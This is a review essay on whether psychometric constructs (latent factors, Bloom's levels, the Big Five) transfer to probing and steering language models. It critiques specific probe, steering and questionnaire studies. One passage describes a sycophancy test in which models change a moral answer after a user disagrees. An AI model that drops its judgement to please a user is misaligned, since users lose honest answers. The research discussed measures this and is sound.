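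A measurement model can fit test scores well even when the test measures nothing. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher scored the tosses as answers to a test. The scores fitted a standard measurement model perfectly, though they reflected no ability. They also point out that a model with five continuous factors predicts the same averages and correlations as a model with six distinct types of people, so those statistics alone can't rule out that the Big Five traits are really six personality types. Someone looking for types in a language model would look for clusters of activations rather than directions, and adding a vector between two clusters at half strength might produce activations that match no type.

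The axes are also partly a matter of choice. If an analysis finds two uncorrelated factors, each item has two loadings, and the predicted correlation between two items is the dot product of their loadings. Rotating both axes together changes the loadings but leaves every dot product the same, so the model fits exactly as well as before. Psychologists generally pick a rotation that makes the factors easy to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish between treating factors as "real dimensions", which takes a lot of proof, and treating them as a convenient frame of reference. If a language model's activations covered the same space of personality differences, a linear probe could recover the five named traits, but it could recover five other axes in that space equally well, so its success would not favour the psychologists' axes over the others.

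### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if the same relation between factor and answers holds in different groups. To check this, we need a baseline for each item, its expected answer at a fixed level of the factor:

answer = baseline + loading × factor + error

Suppose a questionnaire treats foreign travel as a sign of openness. A rich person has probably travelled more than an equally open poor person, so the item has a higher baseline among the rich. Comparing the groups' average scores would then confuse openness with income. The item's loading, which is how much the answer changes with openness, could also differ between the groups. To check for these differences, researchers usually start by asking whether the same items belong to the same factors in each group. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the baselines as well, and check at each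 step whether the model fits noticeably worse.

A language model differs from human respondents far more than people in different income groups differ from each other. Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model's ability to give plausible answers does not mean a scale remains valid for it, and notes that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

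### Causes and summaries

Factor analysis assumes that a construct causes people's answers. For example, dominant people say they would make good military leaders because they are dominant. Psychologists call such a construct *reflective*, because its indicators reflect it. A *formative* construct only summarises its indicators. Researchers calculate socioeconomic status, for instance, from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise therefore improves someone's status, but there is no separate status that could rise first and increase their pay.

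The distinction affects which evidence is relevant. The indicators of a reflective construct should correlate because they share a cause, and dropping one of several good items should leave the construct the same. Income and education need not correlate for status to be a useful summary, but leaving out income would change what "status" means. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, think the two-way division is too simple. They distinguish indicators that belong together conceptually and affect a construct from indicators that a researcher only adds up.

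A formative category is a doubtful target for steering, because there may be no single cause to strengthen. A "status" vector could be a mixture of income, education and postcode, like a "risk" vector that mixes boldness about money with boldness about health. The model might still have a single direction for status, though, since people write about social class as if it were one thing, even if it is a summary of several.

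### Differences between people and processes within a person

Even a reflective construct with excellent fit may describe only how people differ. Borsboom and colleagues use the example of the sentence that Einstein could not have come up with his famous equation without extraordinary intelligence. The standard factor model supports the claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. A cause has to vary along with its effect, and the model treats each person's level as a constant, so supposing that Einstein had been less intelligent amounts in practice to supposing that someone else had been tested.

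Height is the same dimension within a person as between people, since platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Nobody had shown that this was true of intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. The account includes perception, memory and insight, but none of the steps requires general intelligence.

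Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated individuals who had different numbers of factors. When they analysed the whole group at one point in time, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even though most of the individuals had some other structure.

Molenaar's *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) generalised the argument by borrowing the idea of *ergodicity* from physics. A process is ergodic if following one individual over time gives the same statistics as observing many individuals at once. Hamaker and Schuurman explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* (2025) that the statistics must stay constant over time and be the same for every person, including the averages. Learning and ageing break the first condition, and ordinary individual differences break the second.

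When these conditions fail, even the sign of a relationship can change. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives typing as an example. People who type faster make fewer mistakes, because good typists are both fast and accurate, but any one of them makes more mistakes when forced to type faster.

Borsboom and colleagues also cite evidence from real people. Work from 1998 found that the Big Five structure across people differed substantially from the structure of individuals' own variation over time. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a comparison across six samples in which fear and avoidance always correlated positively across people. Within individuals, the correlation was sometimes absent and, for a small share of them, negative.

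The argument has limits. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited the objection with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. That makes it harder to call a factor a cause of differences between people without claiming anything about what happens within each person. Borsboom and Haslbeck also point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Patterns between people can rule out some theories of what happens inside them, even if they rarely reveal the mechanism directly.

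### One model trained on many people's text

Even if the Big Five are an excellent description of how people differ, a language model need not have five matching directions. Price, engine power and seat quality go together across the cars on sale, so a factor analysis might well find a "luxury" factor, but a mechanic who opened a single car would not find a luxury component. Similarly, if the process that produces one person's answers need not contain the Big Five factors, a program that imitates those answers need not contain them either.

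The best reply is that a language model is not much like a single person, because it learns from text by a vast number of people. Predicting the next word is easier with information about what sort of person is writing. For example, someone who mentions colour-coded folders will probably also mention arriving early. A compact summary of such regularities would be useful in training, so a dimension that exists only between people could become a variable inside the model. Similarly, a program that predicts the specifications of cars might well represent the luxury factor, even though no part of a car corresponds to it.

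This makes matching directions plausible but not guaranteed. The model might store many narrow associations instead of one broad trait, or use different axes. It also learns from text that reflects stereotypes and word meanings as well as real differences in behaviour. "Talkative" and "outgoing" would appear in similar sentences even if talkative people were no more outgoing than anyone else. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) makes the related argument that the word meanings built into both questionnaires and language-based models obscure the difference between statistics and measurement.

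The distinction between people and processes also matters when a developer steers a model. Frising and Balcells, for example, derived their trait weights by comparing fictional people with one another. Adding a vector made that way to one character's activations is meant to change that character, but it could instead replace the character with someone else who is more conscientious and perhaps also older, politer and more religious, if conscientious people tend to be described that way in the text. In the typing example, this would be like trying to make the same typist type faster and getting a better typist instead.

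## Reasoning levels: Bloom's taxonomy

Bloom's taxonomy began as a shared vocabulary for people who set exams. Teachers often said students should "really understand" a subject, and a group of college examiners who first met in Boston in 1948 wanted to specify what a student who really understood would do. *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues, 1956) sorted the behaviours that teachers hope to produce into six classes. Lee Cronbach, who helped develop the idea of construct validity in the same years, attended at least one of the group's conferences.

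Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl led the 2001 revision, which turned the names of the levels into verbs and moved creating above evaluating. Anderson (1999) had described the revision while it was in progress, in *Rethinking Bloom's Taxonomy*.

| 1956 | 2001 | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | 1. Remember | Retrieves facts, terms or concepts from memory |
| 2. Comprehension | 2. Understand | Constructs meaning, for example by summarising or explaining |
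| 3. Application | 3. Apply | Uses a procedure in a given situation |
| 4. Analysis | 4. Analyse | Breaks something into parts and works out how they relate |
| 5. Synthesis | 6. Create | Puts elements together into a new whole |
| 6. Evaluation | 5. Evaluate | Makes judgements using criteria and standards |

The revision also sorts objectives by type of knowledge, such as facts or procedures, so the levels and knowledge types form a grid. Remembering a date and remembering how to do long division are at the same level but in different cells.

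### Library shelves or a ladder

Bloom and colleagues wanted their scheme to be a true taxonomy, which they thought must order its classes to match a real order in the things it classifies. They thought other classifications needed only to be clear and useful. A library, for example, can shelve fiction and nonfiction separately without implying that one is more complex than the other. In their taxonomy, if problems at the lowest level require behaviour A, those at the next level should require A and B, and those at the level above should require A, B and C.

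This is the claim that the levels form a *cumulative hierarchy*. If it is true, students should get problems that need only A right more often than problems that need A and B, and few students should do well on complex problems but badly on simple ones. Bloom and colleagues checked both predictions against their own exams and saw "an unmistakable trend" in favour of the hierarchy, though they admitted the evidence was not entirely satisfactory.

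Difficulty is a weak test, because a question can be hard for reasons unrelated to its level. Most people would find it harder to recall the date of an obscure treaty than to judge which of two essays is clearer. Later researchers therefore looked at correlations between levels. If applying a rule depends on understanding it, and understanding it depends on remembering it, scores at neighbouring levels should correlate more strongly than scores at distant levels. In the simplest case, the correlations multiply, so if remembering and understanding correlate at 0.7, and so do understanding and applying, then remembering and applying should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Psychologists call this pattern a *simplex*. If general ability alone explained the scores and affected every level equally, all three correlations would be the same.

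In the 1960s, Russell Kropp and Howard Stoker collected the most widely used data on Bloom's taxonomy. They wrote tests around four reading passages, with questions at all six levels, and gave them to several thousand high-school students in Florida. In 1966 they reported that scores generally fell as the level rose, but that synthesis and evaluation did not fit neatly into the order.

Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973), in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom’s Taxonomy*, looked for direct links between levels. In a strict ladder, each level should link directly only to its neighbours. They also added a general ability factor, because able students tend to do well on every kind of question. Much of the connection between the higher levels then disappeared. They proposed a structure more like a Y than a ladder, with knowledge, comprehension and application as the stem, analysis on one branch,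 and synthesis and evaluation on the other.

In 1978 George Seddon reviewed the research and concluded that no one had shown whether the hierarchy existed. Hill and McGaw tested the simplex again in 1981, using Kropp and Stoker's data and newer statistical methods. The pattern fitted only after they removed knowledge, the level on which all the others are supposed to rest. Kreitzer and Madaus reviewed the evidence in 1994 and still found it mixed. The positions of synthesis and evaluation in the hierarchy were among the main doubts.

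Some results are more favourable. Gallini (1983), in *A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data*, studied pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 in a programme for gifted children. The results mostly supported placing analysis before synthesis and evaluation. But the pupils were unusual, and the test covered only higher-level thinking, so it could not show whether the hierarchy extends to the lower levels. More recently, Fox and Golden, in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling to Investigate Learning Taxonomy Assumptions*, noted that few studies have examined the assumptions behind either version of the taxonomy, though both are widely used.

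The 2001 revision loosened the original hierarchy. Krathwohl explained in 2002 that the new categories still run roughly from simple to complex but may overlap. Students do not clearly show six evenly spaced steps, so researchers should not expect to find them in a language model either.

### Agreeing on a level

Even a useful taxonomy requires people to agree on how to classify things. Bloom and colleagues gave readers ten objectives to classify as practice, but their answer key shows that they were themselves unsure about two of them. For example, they classed the ability to recognise artistic quality in music and art as either analysis or evaluation.

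Exam questions are harder to classify than objectives because the level depends on what the student already knows. Bloom and colleagues describe two boys who solve the same algebra problem. One remembers it from class, while the other has never seen it and works it out from general principles. Their written answers may be identical, but the second boy is doing something more complex. The committee therefore had to make assumptions about students' lessons. It classed a question about why sunburn is worst at midday as application, assuming that the problem was new to the student. If the class had already covered it, the question would test knowledge.

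In *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions*, a recent study of a pharmacy course, the course director assigned every exam question to the combined knowledge and comprehension level, the lowest in a simplified scheme. Software using the 2001 levels put 14% of the instructors' questions in one year at Analyse, but the director rejected those labels. Students' scores on questions written by ChatGPT did not differ significantly between Remember and Understand within the same course and year, although another comparison involving Remember questions did show a difference.

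A probe trained on such labels learns to reproduce someone's decisions about questions, and it can do so very accurately without detecting the difference between the two boys.

### Reading the levels from activations

The most direct search for Bloom's levels in language models is Raimondi and Gabbrielli's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026). They gave 1,128 questions, 188 from each level, to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on five-sixths of the questions to choose among the six levels, then tested it on the rest. They did this six times, holding out a different sixth each time.

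The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They first crossed 90% at layer 2 in Qwen, layer 4 in both Llama-based models and layer 11 in Gemma. Most mistakes were between neighbouring levels, such as Analyse and Evaluate, and none were between Remember and Create. The typical mistake was about one level off, whereas wrong levels picked at random would be 2.3 levels off on average.

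The wording of the questions may give away their levels. "Define" suggests Remember, "compare" suggests Analyse and "design" suggests Create. In a collection used for *Question classification based on Bloom's taxonomy cognitive domain* (2020), one question at the knowledge level begins "Memorize and recall the periodic table". Raimondi and Gabbrielli therefore trained two classifiers on the text alone. One used word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily, and got 73% right. The other used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, and got 62% right.

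A classifier using only word counts therefore achieves most of the improvement from 16.7% to 90%. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute at least part of the remaining 17 points to something beyond surface wording. But activations can also reflect word order, which word counts ignore. They can distinguish "What is the best way to" from "the best way is what", which contain nearly the same words, without representing how demanding a question is. A classifier that used short phrases as well as single words would be a stricter comparison.

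Two other details suggest that the probes detect wording. Word counts did better than sentence embeddings, as we would expect if particular verbs mattered more than overall meaning, though the embeddings may have been a poor match for the task. Qwen's probe also reached 90% after only two of 36 layers, which is probably too early for the model to have worked out what a question demands.

The probes also confused Apply with Create, which are three levels apart, so their errors did not simply follow the order of the six levels. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this happened because both kinds of question tend to be phrased as commands. If so, the probes were responding to the form of the request. The tasks may also be similar in substance, since both require the student to produce something. "Write a function that reverses a list" could belong to either level, depending on whether the student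 has learned a procedure for it.

Without using a probe, Raimondi and Gabbrielli also averaged the activations for each level and found that the distances between neighbouring averages grew from layer to layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because activations generally get longer as layers add to them, so the distance between almost any two group averages would tend to grow. A better test of order would compare distant levels. If the averages lay at equal intervals along a line, Remember would be five times as far from Create as from Understand, but if the levels were six unrelated categories, the two distances could be the same. Raimondi and Gabbrielli leave the overall ordering open.

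### Two sources in one dataset

The 1,128 questions came from two datasets. *Dataset of computer science course queries from students* (Zaman, Islam and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,811 questions that students asked in computer science courses. *EduQG* (Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues, 2022) contains multiple-choice questions that educators wrote for free online textbooks, such as "How could Spaniards obtain encomiendas?" Raimondi and Gabbrielli combined the two so that the probes could not rely on a single format.

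But nearly all the textbook questions are at the lower levels. Of the 903 with a Bloom label, 660 are at Remember, 114 at Understand, 110 at Apply, 19 at Analyse and none at Evaluate or Create. So all the Evaluate and Create questions that Raimondi and Gabbrielli used must have come from the computer science students, as must at least 169 of the 188 Analyse questions.

Suppose the dataset included as many textbook questions as its balanced design allowed. Textbooks would then supply 100% of the Remember questions, 61% of Understand, 59% of Apply, 10% of Analyse and none of the rest. A probe that could detect only the source could label every textbook question Remember and every student question, say, Evaluate. It would correctly label all 188 Remember questions and all 188 Evaluate questions, giving an accuracy of 33% (376 of 1,128), twice the rate expected by chance.

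The source of the questions cannot explain 90% accuracy by itself, because a probe still has to distinguish Evaluate from Create among the students' questions. But it could explain much of the apparent order. In this mix, the share of textbook questions falls steadily as the level rises, so nearby levels would look alike and distant levels would look different even if the model represented no hierarchy. A probe could also separate a Remember question about colonial history from a Create question about data structures by topic alone.

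Researchers could check this by training and testing a probe on the student questions alone. They could also train one on the textbook questions and test it on the student questions, at least for the lower levels. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the source of the questions would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Steering towards Create

Raimondi and Gabbrielli also tried to raise the Bloom level by steering one model. For each lower level, they built a difference-of-means vector pointing from that level towards Create, and added it while the model wrote. The probe's reading of the steered activations rose by 1 to 1.5 levels on average, and rose further when they added more of the vector.

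The score was circular because the vector and the probe came from the same labelled activations. At the layer where the researchers add the vector, a dose of 1 moves the average Remember activation exactly onto the average Create activation. Much of the vector remains in the residual stream at later layers, so a probe's reading there can rise even if the text gets no more creative.

When the vector was added at layer 20, the probe still registered a higher level, but the model wrote "Also also the graph graph interpretation interpretation is important important". Steering at earlier layers gave better text. A passage that had asked about the differences between a histogram and a bar graph asked instead about the key features of a graph and how to interpret its data. That might be a step up from Understand or another question at the same level. Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge that the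 probe's reading does not establish a change in the output, and say that no automatic classifier was reliable enough to grade the text.

### Steering feedback on students' code

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, did grade the text their steered model wrote. They used a language model to write C++ exercises, correct and faulty answers, and feedback on those answers at each of Bloom's levels. The 3,000 data points covered ten topics, such as loops and pointers, with separate topics for training and testing. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, to write this kind of feedback, then tried to steer it to one level at a time. GPT-4o and Claude judged which level each steered text mainly showed.

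One method added a standard difference-of-means vector to the residual stream. The researchers' own method worked on *queries*, the lists of numbers that the attention mechanism uses to look up information in earlier tokens. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately, first rewrote each query as a longer list in which most numbers were close to zero. If z is that list and c_k is the average list for level k, the method repeatedly adjusted z to increase

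P(target) = exp(−|z − c_target|²) / Σ exp(−|z − c_k|²)

where the sum covers all six levels. Working out the gradient shows that each step moves z in the direction

c_target − Σ P(k) c_k

which is the target's average minus a weighted average of all six. The method is therefore a close relative of the difference of means, except that the weights change as z moves.

The judges placed 22% to 25% of the texts from the standard vector at the intended level, and 25% to 27% of the texts from the new method. The table gives GPT-4o's figure first and Claude's second, in per cent. The last column gives the combined share of texts judged to be at Evaluate or Create, whichever level the vector was for.

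| Intended level | New method, at intended level | Standard vector, at intended level | Standard vector, at Evaluate or Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 10.8 / 16.5 | 9.7 / 13.1 | 2.1 / 1.2 |
| Understand | 28.9 / 19.3 | 21.5 / 15.1 | 14.9 / 17.9 |
| Apply | 8.4 / 10.8 | 1.6 / 1.1 | 28.5 / 25.7 |
| Analyse | 31.0 / 35.4 | 46.4 / 55.6 | 35.9 / 33.4 |
| Evaluate | 54.7 / 55.8 | 45.6 / 46.2 | 47.6 / 51.5 |
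| Create | 18.4 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 19.1 | 72.3 / 77.3 |
| Average | 25.4 / 27.1 | 22.2 / 25.0 | |

### Why ignoring the target scores one in six

The 55% for Evaluate is weak evidence that steering worked. Phi already leaned strongly towards Evaluate without steering, so a method that did nothing would also score well there.

Suppose that a method ignores its target and always produces the six levels in the same proportions, q₁ to q₆. When the target is level 1, its hit rate is q₁, when the target is level 2 it is q₂, and so on. The average over the six targets is

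(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ + q₆) / 6 = 1/6 ≈ 16.7%

because the proportions add up to 1. The result is the same whether the method spreads its texts evenly or always produces Evaluate.

DISCO-Q, a method in the comparison that adds a fixed vector to the queries, behaved almost exactly like this. Claude classified between 43.6% and 43.7% of its texts as Evaluate and between 14.0% and 14.1% as Understand, whichever level the researchers were aiming for. Its average hit rate was 16.7%. A variant of the new method that penalised large changes to z scored 84% for Evaluate with Claude as judge, but only because it produced Evaluate at least three-quarters of the time for every target. Its average hit rate was 18.9%.

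The standard vector scored 5 to 8 percentage points above 16.7%, and the new method 9 to 10. Those gains are small but probably real. For example, Claude placed 16.5% of the new method's texts at Remember when that was the target, compared with about 3% when the target was another level. The new method's advantage over the standard vector is less certain, because it is 2 to 3 points and the two judges differ by nearly 3 points on the standard vector alone.

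Control also appears weak under a separate grading scheme. Claude scored each text from 0 (not at all) to 2 (fully) on how well it displayed the intended level. The new method averaged about 0.5 across the six levels, with 0.13 for Remember, although its texts were nearly always fluent and on topic.

### An ordering without six levels

The new method had the better hit rate, but the standard vector moved the feedback much further along the scale. As the intended level rose from Remember to Create, the share of the standard vector's texts placed in the top two levels rose at every step, from 2% to 72% according to GPT-4o and from 1% to 77% according to Claude. With the new method, the share rose only from 56% to 61% according to GPT-4o, and from 55% to 62% according to Claude.

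We might expect this if Phi's activations contained one rough dimension from lower to higher levels. We could then use a vector to push the text up or down, but would struggle to stop it at a particular level in the middle. The standard vector for Remember seldom produced text at that level. Claude classified 80% of the texts produced with that vector as Analyse, a larger share than for the Analyse vector.

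The dimension might be the type of feedback rather than cognitive complexity. Feedback on a program can describe the code, criticise it or propose changes, and a judge might call these Analyse, Evaluate and Create. A vector that made feedback more critical would then raise its Bloom level without requiring deeper thought. The new method's sample outputs raise a similar doubt about Apply and Create, because few readers could tell the two apart without the labels. In one Apply output, the model suggests that the student try rotating the list the other way or explore a more efficient approach, and in one Create output, it suggests that the student use references or explore a more elegant technique.

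The judge GPT-4o placed 52% of the texts from the standard Remember vector at Understand and 36% at Analyse, while the other judge, Claude, placed 6% at Understand and 80% at Analyse, so they must have disagreed about at least 47% of the texts. Grading errors may therefore explain some of the failure to hit the intended level. Testing the judges on the researchers' training feedback, which was written for known levels, would help show how much. If they identified the right level only 50% of the time, the 27% result would look considerably better.

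### Comparing 90% with 27%

Both figures come from a choice among six levels, where guessing gives 16.7%. They are consistent with language models representing Bloom's levels clearly while steering can barely control them, since a category can be decodable without being controllable. But they do not establish this, because almost everything else about the two measurements differed.

| | Raimondi and Gabbrielli | Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas |
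|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek's Llama | Phi-3-mini |
| Text | Questions from students and textbooks | Feedback on C++ code |
| Task | Read a question | Write feedback |
| Correct level | Label in the source dataset | Level the researchers aimed for |
| Who decides the result | A linear probe | GPT-4o and Claude |

Questions usually contain a verb that helps identify the level, but feedback may not. A comment on a student's program is also itself a judgement of somebody's work, which may be why Phi leaned towards Evaluate and why the judges rarely chose Apply. The levels could work well for exam questions and still fit feedback badly.

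To measure the gap between reading a level from a model's activations and controlling it by steering, a researcher would need to use the same model and texts for both. They could train a probe on Phi's activations as it processes feedback written for each level, test the probe on new topics, and then steer Phi to write feedback on those topics. If the probe reached 90%, steering stayed at 27%, and the judges could recognise the intended levels, the gap would be hard to attribute to the data.

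### The question, the wording or the thinking

EdTech Books' *Bloom's Taxonomy* introduces the scheme as "a taxonomy of different kinds of thinking and learning", but the original committee recognised that the same question could require different thinking from different students. Both studies of language models label texts by level, so neither directly tests whether a model thinks differently at different levels.

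The example of the two boys with the algebra problem also applies to language models, because a question and its answer may have appeared many times in a model's training data. "Design an algorithm to sort a list" is a Create question for a beginner, but a model can answer it by reproducing a standard method. The probe would presumably still classify the question as Create, because the researchers trained it on labels that are the same whoever answers.

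The three possibilities would produce different probe results. If a probe responds to wording, it should label "List the flaws in this argument" as Remember, because "list" is a typical Remember verb. The label should be Evaluate if the probe responds to what the question demands. To test for thinking, a researcher could show the model a finished sorting program and then ask it to design one. The request would be the same as it would be without the example, but the model would only have to copy. A probe that tracks the model's thinking should then change its label from Create to Remember.

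## Personality traits: the Big Five

The Big Five rest on much stronger human evidence than Bloom's hierarchy, and they were derived from language, which is also what language models learn from. The psychologists who developed them started from the *lexical hypothesis*, the idea that people invent words for the differences between individuals that matter most in daily life. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected about 18,000 English words for describing people from a dictionary. Later researchers shortened the list, asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on the remaining words, and applied factor analysis to the ratings. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five factors in several samples in 1961, and Lewis Goldberg found them again in 1990 with much longer lists of adjectives. Questionnaires now mostly use statements such as "I am the life of the party" and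 "I get chores done right away".

### How well the five traits describe people

In a 2005 study by Robert McCrae and colleagues, students in 50 cultures each rated someone they knew, and the five factors appeared in most of the cultures. Trait scores also predict things the questionnaire doesn't measure. For example, conscientious people tend to live longer. In 2019 Christopher Soto retested 78 published links between Big Five traits and life outcomes, and 87% of them held up, though the effects were typically about three-quarters as strong as first reported. Most of these links are modest. A trait score predicts someone's average behaviour over many occasions better than their behaviour on a single occasion.

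The main rival to the Big Five is HEXACO, a six-factor model that Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee based on studies of personality words in several languages. Its factors are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Honesty-humility, the added factor, covers sincerity and lack of greed. Respondents say, for example, whether they would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught. HEXACO also changes the boundary between emotional stability and agreeableness. A quick temper counts mainly as low emotional stability in the Big Five but as low agreeableness in HEXACO. Someone who finds an "agreeableness" vector in a language model would therefore still need to establish whether it matches the Big Five trait or the HEXACO one.

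The five factors replicate less well outside literate, urban populations. Michael Gurven and colleagues (2013) gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to 632 Tsimane adults, who live by farming, hunting and gathering in the Bolivian Amazon. Answers to items meant to measure the same trait were not strongly correlated, and the five-factor model did not fit them well. The fit was no better among Tsimane who spoke Spanish or had been to school, or when 430 adults rated their spouses instead of themselves. Two factors, roughly prosociality and industriousness, described the answers better.

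Part of the trouble came from reverse-scored items, where agreeing lowers the trait score, such as "I don't talk a lot" for extraversion. When Gurven and colleagues dropped these items, factors resembling three of the five traits appeared, but the overall fit remained poor. In 2019 Rachid Laajaj and colleagues found similar problems in face-to-face surveys across 23 low- and middle-income countries. So the Big Five are a good summary of how people differ in the populations that write most of the internet, but perhaps not everywhere.

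### Turning one model into many respondents

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ from one another, but a language model is a single program, so a researcher who gives it a questionnaire has to decide what counts as a different respondent.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, treated repeated runs of the same model as different people. They gave a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, to 365 British adults, and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Runs of the same model differed only by chance and in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

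The six-factor model failed for all three language models. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the analysis produced correlations between factors larger than 1, the maximum possible value, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. The researchers then derived factors from the data instead of specifying them in advance. Most of the resulting groups of items made no psychological sense. For both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items.

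A general tendency to agree could produce such a factor. If the model agrees slightly more with every item in one run, its score rises on "I plan ahead and organize things" but falls on "I make decisions based on the feeling of the moment", because agreeing with the second item counts against conscientiousness. Scores on the reverse-scored items for all six traits would therefore rise and fall together across runs.

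Average scores can hide this problem. Among the British adults, honesty-humility correlated at −0.57 with psychopathy, as expected. In GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlation was positive, at 0.41, which made the problem obvious. In GPT-4 it was −0.24, which looks human even though the items behind the two scores did not form sensible groups.

These results don't show that models have no traits. The six-factor model did not fit the British adults well either. On one common index, where 0 means no better than assuming that all items are unrelated and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. More importantly, 400 runs of one model may be more like one person filling in the same questionnaire 400 times in an afternoon than like 400 people. That person's answers would vary a little, but mostly for reasons unrelated to personality, so there would be no reason to expect six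 factors. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that honesty and psychopathy should be negatively related even then. But a correlation between people need not hold within one person. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, yet the same person tends to make more mistakes when typing faster.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, created more varied respondents by putting one of 50 short biographies in the prompt. One biography describes someone who blogs about saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts. Combining each biography with 25 variations in wording gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each of 18 models. Each respondent took two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Each item was in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

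The table shows how strongly the two questionnaires agreed. The second column gives the average correlation between two measures of the same trait. The third gives the average size of the correlation between measures of different traits, calculated from the gap that Serapio-García and colleagues report.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
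| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B, without instruction training | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Models that had only learned to predict text showed no agreement, while large models further trained to follow instructions reached 0.90, which is strong convergent validity. Discriminant validity was weaker. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, measures of *different* traits correlated at 0.56 on average, so much of the agreement in the second column may come from something that all five traits share. The researchers wanted a gap of at least 0.40 between the two columns, which GPT-4o achieved and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

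The design could create some of this overlap. Both questionnaires used the same 25 variations in wording, so a wording that made a model more positive would raise its scores on both. Another source, according to Lin, is training a model to be agreeable, which can push its answers towards the desirable end of every scale and make items look more consistent than they are.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested in both experiments. Two tests agreed at 0.84 in one, but no sensible factors emerged in the other. These results are compatible because a model given a biography can infer what such a person would probably say and answer many items accordingly, while without a biography little except chance distinguishes one run from the next. The questionnaire may therefore measure the character in the prompt rather than any personality of the model's own.

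The large models played such characters well. Serapio-García and colleagues also prompted for each trait at nine levels, using adjectives such as "extremely talkative" or "a bit silent". In 11 of 12 models, the average rank correlation between requested level and questionnaire score was at least 0.80. In one version of Flan-PaLM, openness stayed near the middle of the scale when the prompts targeted other traits, though conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more. The five traits are therefore fairly separable as instructions in a prompt.

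### From self-description to behaviour

A model that scores as agreeable on a questionnaire may not act agreeably. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models. A card game measured risk-taking, and a word-association test measured social bias. The honesty test measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same when it reviewed its answers. The sycophancy test measured whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

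About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviours were statistically significant, well above the roughly 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant ones went in the direction that human research predicts, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The questionnaire scores were apparently related to behaviour, but not in the way that the trait names suggest.

Larger models showed the predicted direction more often, in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, although only the last figure was clearly above 50%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may match the human pattern more closely.

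This comparison has the same weakness as the one with 400 runs. Within each model, only the general system prompt, the temperature and chance varied, so personality may have varied too little to predict anything. A second experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem by changing the traits deliberately. When prompts told the models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Prompts that described a self-controlled character raised self-reported self-control but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. They also raised self-reported conscientiousness more than self-control and lowered self-reported agreeableness, so even the self-reports did not change selectively.

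The sycophancy result can be read another way, because an agreeable person can be kind without giving up a moral opinion, and a single task is a poor measure of any trait in people or models. Serapio-García and colleagues did find prompted traits in social media posts written by models. The safest reading is that a personality prompt reliably changes how a model describes itself and how it sounds, but changes its decisions much less reliably.

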